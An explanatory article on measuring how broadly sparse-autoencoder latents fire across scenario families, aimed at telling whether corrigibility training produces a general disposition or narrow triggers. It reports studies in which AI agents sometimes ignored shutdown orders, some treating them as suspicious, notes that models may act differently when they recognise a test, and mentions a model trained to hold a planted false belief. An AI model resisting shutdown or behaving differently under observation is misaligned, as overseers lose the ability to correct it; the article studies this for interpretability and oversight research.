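# Measuring how broadly a sparse-autoencoder latent fires across contexts

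## What a latent is and why its breadth matters for corrigibility

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part, called a latent, stays at zero on most text and fires, or takes a positive value, on the rest. A latent's breadth is the range of situations in which it fires. Breadth matters when someone trains a model to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it, and wants to know what the training changed inside the model. A latent that fires across many kinds of correction would be some evidence of one general tendency, while several latents that each fire on a single wording would suggest something shallower.

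### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activation vector. The individual numbers (the neurons) rarely have a stable meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than the layer has dimensions, so the features overlap.

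*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a layer with two numbers and three feature directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength *t*, measuring along the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel to zero and no method can recover them. Overlap therefore does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

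A sparse autoencoder relies on the same sparsity, at a much larger scale and with directions that nobody knows in advance. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write it as two equations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the activation vector for one token. The top equation is the encoder. Its matrix has one row per latent, and multiplying a latent's row by *x* measures how strongly that latent's pattern is present. The function σ then sets low values to zero. The output, *f*(*x*), is the sparse code, which has one number per latent, nearly all of them zero. The bottom equation is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up the directions of the latents that fired, each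 scaled by its latent's value. Training pushes the rebuilt vector close to *x* while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of firing latents small. The list of latents, or dictionary, is much longer than the activation vector. Sun and colleagues worked with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

A sparse autoencoder learns its latents from unlabelled activations alone (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023), and people name each latent later by looking at the text on which it fires. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted latents from a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The best-known latent from Claude 3 Sonnet responds to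 the Golden Gate Bridge. On the sentence "We drove over the Golden Gate Bridge at dusk", a latent of this kind would be zero on "We drove over the", positive on "Golden Gate Bridge", and zero again on "at dusk". Anthropic reports that the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fires on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian, and on a picture of it.

Many papers call latents "features". The separate word "latent" is useful because a unit of the autoencoder may not correspond to anything the model uses.

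### What corrigibility means

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist one. Their definition sets at least four requirements:

- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
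- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Even shutdown, the simplest of these requirements, turned out to be hard to specify. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that pursues its normal goal unless someone presses a shutdown button, and that receives a fixed payoff for shutting down once the button is pressed. They proved that the agent will accept some loss to keep the button from being pressed if the payoff is too low, or to get it pressed if the payoff is too high. They were also sceptical of adding a penalty for each known form of resistance, because an agent that still has a reason to resist has a reason to search for a form the penalties missed.

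Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a later formal statement. Take an agent with goal *G* in state *s*, and let *A*(*s*) be the set of actions that are optimal for it. Now imagine a world that differs in one respect: in some set *C* of future states, updates sent through the designated channels fail, and the agent keeps *G*. Let *A*<sub>C</sub>(*s*) be the optimal actions there. The goal is corrigible if

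$$A(s) = A_C(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every set } C.$$

Informally, a guarantee that the agent's goal would survive an update never changes what the agent has reason to do, so the agent gains nothing by arranging one. Hudson also wants to remove the incentive behind a whole class of actions, because developers cannot list every way an agent could block an update.

### One disposition or many triggers

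Both definitions concern agents with explicit goals, whereas a language model acquires its behaviour from training. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes several ways to train a model for corrigibility: reinforcement learning with a corrigibility score as the reward, human or model feedback that favours deference, and written principles devoted to corrigibility alone. Any such method can reward the model only in the situations that training includes. The model may therefore have learned a general disposition, which is one internal tendency that produces the behaviour across situations, including new ones. Or it may have learned a collection of triggers, which are separate responses that each depend on a narrow cue and that together look like a disposition on the prompts tried so far.

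Suppose the training prompts cover three situations: an operator asks the model to shut down, a developer announces that the model will be retrained, and an auditor asks for its logs. A model with a general disposition cooperates in all three because someone responsible for it wants to check or change it. A model with triggers has one response to "shut down" and "terminate", another to "retrain" and a third to "audit". The two models can give identical answers on the training prompts. Their answers would differ on a message such as "The current task has been cancelled by the requesting team", which calls for a stop but contains none of the trigger words.

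That message comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a test that inserted six kinds of shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work and gave the agents a way to check that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, compliance was high but uneven. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of trials on programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified) and 11.7% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2). In a third setting, built from real developers' conversations, it failed to comply with a plain order to stop in 18.2% of trials.

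Triggers could produce this unevenness, but so could a general disposition that something else sometimes overrides. On the command-line tasks, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and most of those came from Qwen. The cancellation message, the only one of the six without a word like "stop" or "terminate", had the lowest non-compliance in all three settings. That counts somewhat against a crude trigger on those words, although the test's standing instructions named "terminate" as an available action, so the cue was never fully absent. But in a side experiment, Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking a request and hid a shutdown message in files and query results that the agent read during its task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of 32 such messages, roughly as a model that reacts to the wording would.

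The trigger hypothesis would become less plausible if a model passed enough of these more varied tests. But each new success could also be explained by one more trigger, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so people also look inside the model.

### Model diffing and where breadth comes in

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after training to find what the training changed. In the simplest version, researchers run the same texts through the original model and the trained one, encode both sets of activations with one sparse autoencoder, and rank the latents by how much their average activation rose. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a base model and its fine-tuned variants as the typical pair.

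A crosscoder is a variant that learns one dictionary for both models but gives each latent two decoder directions, one per model. The lengths of the two directions show where the latent belongs:

$$R = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_{\text{tuned}} \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the latent, and a value near 0 means only the trained model has it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that the standard crosscoder fails after narrow training because the changes are small and rare, and the crosscoder uses its limited number of active latents on what the models have in common. They add a loss term that trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations. With this term, they recovered latents that changed behaviour when strengthened or weakened, including some in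 misaligned models.

A latent that rises after corrigibility training could equally represent a general disposition or a trigger, and diffing alone does not separate the two. In one of the models that Kassem and colleagues studied, training on synthetic documents had planted a false belief related to abortion. One of the strongest latents they found fired most on words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "percent" and "vote", which reflected a real change from training, but one about a single topic. A breadth measure counts how many scenario families a latent fires in, where a scenario family is a set of prompts that share one kind of situation in varied wording, such as shutdown requests or retraining notices. We would expect a general disposition to appear as one latent, or a small group of them, firing in most families of correction, and triggers to appear as several latents that each fire in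 one family.

Diffing can also mislead about breadth. Shi and colleagues describe work on crosscoders in which the latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. The same gap appeared in a toy model when the dictionary was small, and disappeared when the dictionary was large enough. Some apparent breadth may therefore come from the crosscoder's training, not the language model's.

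No published study seems to have applied a full set of breadth measures to a latent produced by corrigibility training. The measures come from research on latents for other things, such as languages, values, reasoning and misaligned personas, so applying them to corrigibility is an extrapolation for now.

### Breadth, specificity and density

Breadth is easy to confuse with specificity and density. A latent is specific if it fires only when its concept is present, so a latent for correction should not fire when nobody is correcting anything. Density is the share of all tokens on which a latent fires. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

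A latent that fires on the word "please" would be broad, because it would fire in shutdown requests, retraining notices and audits. It would also be far from dense, firing on about one token in several hundred. But it would fire in requests for recipes too, so it would not be specific to correction, and its breadth would be no evidence of a corrigible disposition.

A latent that fired only on the phrase "emergency halt" in an overseer's message would be specific without having the other properties. It would fire rarely, only during correction, and in only one family, as the trigger hypothesis predicts. Latents this narrow exist for ordinary vocabulary. Shi and colleagues discuss one in Gemma 2 2B that tracks the single word "short".

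A latent can be dense without being broad only if one kind of text makes up a large share of the corpus. For example, if a fifth of all tokens are program code, a latent that fires on most of the code and nowhere else passes the 10% mark, even though it responds to only one kind of situation, which isn't correction.

Dense latents more often cause the opposite problem, because they look broad. Sun and colleagues found latents in Gemma 2 2B that raise or lower the model's probability of producing words that start with a particular letter. The one for R fires on 16% of tokens. If its firings were independent, it would fire at least once in more than 99.9% of 50-token prompts, so a count of families in which it ever fires would rank it among the broadest latents in the dictionary. Still, dense latents seem to reflect something in the model, so discarding them as noise would be a mistake. When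 Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, far fewer dense latents appeared.

Specificity is also hard to judge from a latent's name. People usually name a latent after the texts on which it fires most strongly, but it can fire more weakly on texts about something else. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

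A latent can also fire in many situations and stand for something different in each. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of latents that seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model's writing towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's example texts the result resembled. The second model rated 4.3% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71.1% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that such latents encode something general that is merely hard to interpret. But if the meaning does shift with the context, a latent like this could fire on shutdown requests, retraining notices and audits while marking only the current topic in each.

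## How often a latent fires in each kind of scenario

The simplest way to measure breadth is to count how often a latent fires in each scenario family and compare the counts. This requires several choices about how to count, some of which can reverse the result.

### What counts as firing

A token-level firing rate is the share of tokens on which a latent's activation exceeds a threshold. A text-level rate is the share of whole texts in which that happens at least once. For latent *i*, family *s* and threshold θ:

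$$r_i^{\text{token}}(s) = \Pr_{\text{tokens in } s}\big[f_i > \theta\big] \qquad r_i^{\text{text}}(s) = \Pr_{\text{texts in } s}\Big[\max_t f_i(x_t) > \theta\Big]$$

The maximum runs over all the tokens *t* of one text.

Researchers use both token-level and text-level rates. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) computes token-level rates separately for each language to find latents specific to one language. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used text-level rates to find how collections of text differ. They fed each text to Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which latents fired anywhere in the text, and ranked the latents by the gap in firing rate between collections. They tested the method on collections with known differences, such as film descriptions sorted by genre. A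 judge model scored how well the top five latents matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same and 0.5 for related, and the average for films was 0.75.

The text-level rate suits corrigibility better, because an order to shut down may take up one sentence of a long prompt. A latent that fires on one token of every 200-token shutdown prompt has a token-level rate of only 0.5%. But taking the maximum over a text's tokens gives a latent that fires once the same score as one that fires throughout. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses latents for document search, reports slightly worse results from taking the maximum than from summing over tokens. It makes sense to report both rates.

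Text-level rates also rise with text length. If a latent fires on each token independently with probability *p*, it fires at least once in *n* tokens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 1%, that is 9.6% of 10-token texts, 39.5% of 50-token texts and 86.6% of 200-token texts. If the audit prompts in a test are long and the shutdown orders are short, a latent unrelated to audits will still fire on a larger share of the audit prompts. Real firings tend to come in runs, so the rate rises more slowly with length, but the families should still have prompts of similar length.

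The threshold can matter just as much. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a latent that kept appearing when they trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small. Its value is typically between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token of a text. It is often active at later tokens too, but at much lower values that they could not interpret. With a threshold of zero, it fires on about 30% of tokens. With a threshold of 14, it would fire on roughly one token in 64, or 1.6%, because their texts were 64 tokens long. The higher threshold would make it easier to see that the latent probably marks the start of a text.

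Using one threshold for every latent doesn't work well, because latents differ in scale. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a write-up of a small experiment on GPT-2 small, uses a fixed threshold of 5. The strongest activation in the experiment was about 13 at layer 6 and 37 at layer 11, so the threshold was 38% of the peak at layer 6 and 14% at layer 11. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) allows each latent its own threshold when defining whether its firing matches that of an underlying feature. The median of a latent's positive activations would be one reasonable choice. A ranking of latents that changes with the threshold isn't very reliable.

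The GPT-2 write-up also illustrates two easy mistakes that can each hide narrow latents. Its first analysis found almost no latents specific to one kind of text, such as Python code or web addresses. The code had averaged over padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length, and had averaged the model's activations before encoding them. After both errors were fixed, all seven kinds of text had a specific latent. The experiment used only 70 texts, and the forum LessWrong rejected the write-up under its rule against AI-written posts, so its numbers deserve little weight.

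### Prompt tokens and response tokens

A latent that fires on the prompt may represent only that the model has read a shutdown request. Firing on the reply is more closely tied to the model's behaviour, although the latent might just track the wording of a polite "yes". Pooling firings on the prompt and the reply makes it impossible to tell these cases apart.

Jiang and colleagues examined prompt and response latents separately in the data used to train Tulu-3, an open model. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt tended to occur with latents for hope in the response, because many of the answers to mathematics problems in the data contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 learned the phrase and also used it on some programming problems, mainly those with several parts and a named character. This learned response was tied to surface features of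 the prompt, and it spread somewhat beyond the situations in training without becoming general.

In that work, one model reads texts that another model may have written, which is fine for describing the texts. Studying a disposition requires activations from the corrigible model itself, recorded while it reads the request and writes its reply.

### Building scenario families

A family of prompts should share a situation and differ in everything else. The direct way to build one is to define the situation ("someone with authority tells the model to stop for good") and have people or a language model write many prompts that vary the wording, the speaker, the task and the length. Families built by hand represent the situations the researcher intended, but they cover only the situations the researcher thought of.

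A researcher could find other kinds of scenario by collecting conversations in which someone corrects a model and using an algorithm to group similar ones. But ordinary text embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, tend to group texts by topic. When Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems this way, they got groups about time and speed, money, and counting objects. When they clustered the solutions using only the latents with labels related to step-by-step reasoning, the groups reflected how the solutions were written, for example with "First" and "Then" or with "so" and "since". Clustering corrections by topic would probably group an order to stop a software build with other software conversations and separate it from an order to stop drafting a letter.

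Using latents to build the families risks circularity, because a latent that helped define a family will fire in that family almost by construction. The clustering should therefore leave out the latents under test or use an autoencoder from a different model.

Clustering can also split one situation into several. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how the parts of a small model, Pythia-14M, respond to giving a particular token in context slightly more weight in the data. They grouped 780,000 such tokens by response and found 510 clusters, half of which matched latents from a related model. One latent matched three clusters, all consisting of the word "and" after commas or list items. Counting clusters would give this latent a breadth of three, although most people would call it one pattern.

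Once the families exist, the average over them should give each family equal weight:

$$\bar{r}_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} r_i(s)$$

Here *S* is the number of families, each weighted equally. Pooling all the prompts would instead give the most weight to the family with the most prompts, which may be shutdown requests, since they are easy to write in bulk. Equal weighting still depends on how the families are divided. Splitting shutdown requests into four families gives them four times the weight of a single family, so the list should be final before anyone looks at the rates.

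### A worked example

The table below gives text-level firing rates for five latents in eight families of correction, all invented for illustration. Latent A is general and fires when someone responsible for the model tries to check or change it. B fires only on the words "shut down". C always fires. D fires when the model agrees to a request of any kind. E fires on several unrelated cues, such as "pause", "retrain" and "audit", at least one of which appears in every family.

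| Scenario family | A (general) | B (one trigger) | C (always on) | D (agreement) | E (several triggers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown requests | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pauses mid-task | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corrected instructions | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Planned retraining | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Audits | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
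| Limits on permissions | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Handover to a human | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rollback of work | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Equal-weight mean** | **0.55** | **0.13** | **0.95** | **0.55** | **0.55** |

Ranking the latents by overall firing rate puts C first, although C is unrelated to correction. A requirement such as firing on 90% of prompts in 90% of families would accept C and reject A. A latent with a low overall rate can still be broad. For example, a latent that fired on 10% of the prompts in every family would rank below B, even though it fired equally often in every family.

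Pooling the prompts makes the comparison worse, because families with more prompts count for more. Suppose 70% of the prompts were shutdown requests and the other families shared the rest equally. B, which has one trigger, would then have a pooled rate of 0.64, higher than the 0.58 for A, the general latent.

The rates for each family are more useful than the mean because they distinguish B from the others. Rates on ordinary prompts, such as requests for recipes, would also distinguish C. But A, D and E have identical columns, so no summary of this table can separate them.

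Some researchers have nonetheless treated the overall rate as a measure of generality. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes the share of tokens on which a latent fires as a measure of how general or specific it is. The paper compared three kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2, found median rates of 0.24%, 0.43% and 1.10%, and concluded that the typical latent of the first kind was the most specific. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) describes a latent that is active on many images as generic.

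A high firing rate is useful to know about, if only because *Position* (2025) found that frequent latents are more likely to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained, but it doesn't measure breadth. The language study mentioned above looked for language-specific latents among those that fire on more than 10% of all tokens, which would make no sense if frequent latents were always general. *ContextBench* (2025), a test of methods for writing text that activates a chosen latent, sorts its 205 latents by density and diversity separately.

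The disposition might be spread over several latents, in which case the firing rate of any one latent would understate it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) records whether each latent fired on each sample and sorts latents whose firing is statistically related into 814 groups. A researcher could then count a text if any latent in the group fires, but this can make triggers look general. For example, if eight latents like B each have a different family as their trigger and fire independently, at least one of them fires on about 91% of the prompts in every family, and the group looks broader than A.

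### Dense latents

Real dictionaries contain latents that resemble C. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports the share of latents that fire more than 90% of the time across several types of autoencoder. The median share was typically between 0.02% and 0.04%, but it reached 10.18% in one autoencoder for a Pythia model. Even a latent below the 10% cut-off for density can look like C at the text level. If a latent fires on 5.8% of tokens, independently for each token, it will fire at least once in 95% of 50-token prompts.

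In 2024, Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents of GPT-2 small. The densest was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more towards the end of a text, while the second densest was active on about 35% and fired more towards the beginning. Another, active on about 20%, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates. Some dense latents had a partner with an almost exactly opposite direction, which Gao and colleagues guessed was a failure of training.

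Later work favours a different explanation. Sun and colleagues found that most latents firing on more than 30% of tokens belong to such an opposite, or antipodal, pair. Latents in the autoencoders they studied can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions around a midpoint needs two latents, one for each side. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that the pairs follow from what the autoencoder is optimised to do, and notes that they disappear when latents may be negative. This also fits the finding that dense latents in Gemma 2 never fire more than half the time. It can't fully explain dense latents in every autoencoder, because some in other models fire more than 90% of the time.

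When two latents fire on opposite sides of a graded quantity's midpoint, the firing rate of either one can misleadingly reduce that quantity to a yes or no. Suppose a latent fires on 45% of tokens in all eight families and its partner fires on most of the remaining tokens. The pair then tracks a quantity that has a value in nearly every text, and the families only determine which side of the midpoint that value falls on.

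Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes:

- Position latents follow the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence.
- Context-binding latents, such as the casino and healthcare pair described earlier, fire over long stretches of text.
- Nullspace latents lie along directions with little direct effect on which word comes next. Some of them regulate how confident the model's predictions are.
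- Alphabet latents, such as the one for words that start with R, made up 20% of the dense latents at the last layer.
- Meaningful-word latents fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, mostly in early layers.
- PCA latents rebuild the single direction along which the model's activations vary most.

None of these six classes has anything to do with correction, but latents from any of them could fire in all eight families. For example, a latent that fires near the beginning of a text will fire in every family whose prompts are short. A dense latent that fires often in every family is therefore more likely to belong to one of these classes than to represent a corrigible disposition. Still, the six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

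*ContextBench* leaves out any latent that fires more than 2% of the time, because results for nearly always-on latents are hard to interpret. Such latents can also be hard to label. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent that fired on 99.3% of samples, and its label predicted its firing poorly, with a score of 0.40 out of 1. Across the whole dictionary, though, density and label quality showed no correlation. A cut-off could also exclude the latent that matters, because a thoroughly corrigible model might represent its deference all the time. For such a latent, the useful comparison would be how strongly it activates during a correction and during ordinary work.

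### How certain the rates are

Suppose each family in the worked example has 100 prompts. Those prompts are not 100 independent pieces of evidence, since many will share an author, a template or a turn of phrase. If *n* prompts come from templates with *m* prompts each, and ρ is the correlation between prompts from the same template, the effective number of prompts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

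With five templates of 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 prompts are worth about 9.5.

The eight families are also a sample from a wider range of situations, and a different researcher would have chosen a different eight. An interval should therefore come from resampling both families and prompts. The researcher draws eight families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws prompts at random within each chosen family, or whole templates if the prompts share them. The researcher then computes the equal-weight mean, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

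For B, resampling only the prompts gives an interval of about 0.12 to 0.14 if the prompts are independent, while resampling the families as well gives roughly 0.01 to 0.35. About a third of the draws leave out the shutdown-request family, which lowers the mean to 0.02, and others include it two or three times. For A, the interval widens only from about 0.52–0.58 to about 0.50–0.60, because its mean doesn't depend on any one family.

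The narrow interval supports claims only about these eight families, so a claim about correction in general should use the wide one. Even the wide one depends on the eight being a fair sample of the ways people correct a model, which is doubtful when a researcher picked them. Eight is also a small number for this kind of resampling. With 10,000 independent prompts per family, B's interval would still run from about 0.02 to 0.35, so finding more kinds of correction would help more than writing more prompts.

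## How evenly firing is spread across scenarios

The equal-weight mean depends on both how often a latent fires and how many families it fires in. The entropy of its firing rates across families isolates the second. Entropy is low if nearly all the firing comes from one family and high if every family contributes about equally.

### From rates to an effective number of families

Let $r_k$ be the latent's firing rate in family *k*. Dividing each rate by the sum of all the rates gives that family's share of the firing:

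$$p_k = \frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}$$

The shares add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. If every family had the same number of prompts and someone picked one of the latent's firings at random, $p_k$ would be the probability that it came from family *k*. The entropy of this distribution, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where a family without any firing adds nothing. The lowest possible value is 0, for a latent that fires in only one family. The highest is the base-2 logarithm of the number of families, for a latent that fires equally often in all of them. With eight families, that is 3 bits.

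Entropy in bits is easier to picture when converted into an effective number of families, 2<sup>*H*</sup>. If a latent fires equally often in *m* families and never in the others, each share is 1/*m*, the entropy *H* is log<sub>2</sub> *m*, and 2<sup>*H*</sup> is *m*. If it fires more often in some of its families than in others, 2<sup>*H*</sup> is the number of equally used families that would give the same entropy.

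In the worked example, latent B fires on 90% of shutdown prompts and on 2% of the prompts in each of the other seven families. Its rates add up to 1.04, so the shutdown family has a share of 0.865 and each of the others has 0.019. The shutdown family adds 0.18 bits and the others add 0.11 bits each, for a total of 0.95 bits, or 1.9 families. Latents A, D and E each get 2.99 bits, or 8.0 families. Latent C, which always fires, gets exactly 3 bits, or 8 families.

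Entropy therefore singles out only B, and it gives its highest score to C. Separating A from C, D and E takes matched controls.

Even B's score is too high for a latent with one trigger. The seven background families add 0.77 of its 0.95 bits directly. The other 0.18 bits arise only because those families reduce the shutdown family's share of the firing to 87%. With no background firing, B would score 0 bits, which is an effective number of exactly one family. The effective number would be 3.1 at a background rate of 5% and 4.6 at 10%. Adding more families also increases the overestimate. If the test had 40 families and B still fired on 2% of the prompts outside the shutdown family, its effective number would be 10.9.

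### Finding units specific to a language or a value

Researchers first used this measure on language models to find specialized neurons. In 2024, Tang and colleagues introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) to find neurons specific to particular languages. They gave a model text in several languages, recorded the share of each language's tokens on which a neuron's activation was positive, and computed the entropy of those shares across languages. After excluding neurons with weak activity, they kept the 1% with the lowest entropy, which could include neurons active mainly for two or three languages.

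In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages and four newer models. In Llama 3.1, the low-entropy neurons were concentrated in layers 17 to 28, whereas Tang and colleagues had found them in both early and late layers. Related languages shared many language-specific neurons. Swedish and Danish, for example, shared 290, about three quarters of each language's total. When Gurgurov and colleagues zeroed the neurons for a question's language and boosted those for another, the model answered in the other language up to 55% of the time.

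Corrigibility is closer to a value than to a language, which is mostly a property of the text. In *Following the Whispers of Values*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the languages with 12 Chinese social values, including justice, dedication and patriotism, and called the measure value activation probability entropy (VAPE). A language model wrote 6,000 stories for each value, each with a dilemma, two choices and a rationale for the choice that upheld the value. Hu and colleagues ran the stories through four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept the 1.5% of neurons with the lowest entropy for English text, or 2% for Chinese.

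They then set the neurons for one value to zero and measured how often the model still supported the value-aligned choice in new stories. Support usually dropped most for the value whose neurons they had removed. The neurons for justice and for the rule of law overlapped heavily, and removing either set strongly affected the other value. These results suggest that selecting neurons by low entropy can find ones that matter for a value. But stories about one value share vocabulary, so some of the neurons may have been responding to the topic.

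*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* adapts Tang and colleagues' method from neurons to latents as SAE-LAPE and applies it to 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. Tang and colleagues ignored activation probabilities below the 95th percentile, which was 0.505 for the neurons of Llama 2 70B. Latents fire so rarely that their 95th percentile was only 0.0007, and a cut-off that low excludes almost nothing. SAE-LAPE instead requires a latent to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in at least one language. It then assigns the latent to every language in which the latent's firing rate is at least half its highest.

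Of about two million latents, 540 belonged to one language and 503 to several. Latents covering two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those covering nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers.

Taken literally, the rules of SAE-LAPE can contradict the entropy. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens in one language and 14% in each of the other fourteen would count as specific to one language, although its effective number is 14.6 out of 15. Entropy changes little when one rate is twice the others. In the corrigibility example, a latent that fires on 60% of shutdown prompts and 30% of all other prompts has an effective number of 7.7 families out of 8. A latent with a high effective number can therefore still fire clearly more often on one kind of correction.

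### Reading high entropy as generality

LAPE, VAPE and SAE-LAPE were all built to find units that fire selectively, which they identify by low entropy. Someone looking for a general corrigible disposition would look for high entropy instead, but high entropy is much weaker evidence of generality than low entropy is of selectivity.

Low entropy is good evidence that a latent responds to something about the language it fires in, because a latent unrelated to language would be very unlikely to do nearly all its firing in one language. High entropy only shows that a latent doesn't distinguish much between the families, which is also true of a latent for the word "please", a latent that marks the start of a text, and latent C. A search for high entropy ranks always-on latents first, while a search for low entropy excludes them.

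Background firing might cause a researcher to miss B when searching for specific latents, but to accept it when searching for general ones. The filters also need to change. SAE-LAPE requires frequent firing in at least one language, which makes sense for specific latents, but a general latent should pass the filter in every family, or at least most of them.

Automatically written labels also tend to be less reliable for high-entropy latents, the ones that look most general. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports a moderate negative correlation between a latent's entropy and how well its label predicts when it fires.

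Still, high entropy can pick out latents that matter in many settings. In the SAE-LAPE experiments, suppressing the latents common to all 15 languages at the strongest setting raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, in every language. The increase ranged from about 10% in English to 26% in Bulgarian. Suppressing the latents for a single language mainly raised perplexity in that language. The broad effect of the shared latents doesn't mean they represented one concept, since a latent that handles punctuation would probably affect every language too.

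### Other quantities called entropy

Papers on latents use the word "entropy" for several different quantities, and a latent can score high on one and low on another.

Token entropy measures how evenly a latent's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) computed it in *TopK Language Models* for language models whose own neurons are sparse, like latents. They totalled each neuron's activation on every token in the vocabulary, divided by the overall sum and took the entropy. Entropy was between 6 and 7 at nearly every layer of the sparse models, compared with about 9.4 in the earliest layers of an ordinary model. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), latents with no close counterpart in a standard autoencoder had a median entropy of 7.8 to 8.0 bits, equivalent to using roughly 220 to 250 tokens equally.

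A latent for "please" has almost no token entropy, but it could have the maximum entropy over scenarios. A latent for computer code would fire on many different tokens but in few scenarios. High scenario entropy combined with low token entropy is a warning that a latent may depend on a few words. Checking for this combination might expose latent E, if E fires on the words "pause", "retrain" and "audit" themselves. But the check could miss E if E fires on whatever token follows the cue, and it could wrongly flag a general latent that fires only on the full stop at the end of a request.

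Takahashi and colleagues also define a semantic entropy to measure whether a neuron's preferred tokens are related in meaning. They take the tokens that activate the neuron most, measure the similarity of every pair, sort the similarities into bins, and compute the entropy over the bins. They interpret a low value as a sign that the tokens are related. However, a set of unrelated words could also score low, because nearly all the pairs would land in the same low-similarity bin. Checking the average similarity would help distinguish the two cases.

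Entropy over layers measures how a latent's activity is spread across a model's layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder on every layer of a model at once. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on a single prompt most were active at only one. Entropy calculated from the totals doesn't show this difference. Entropy over scenarios has the same limitation, since it combines firings that may have different causes on different prompts.

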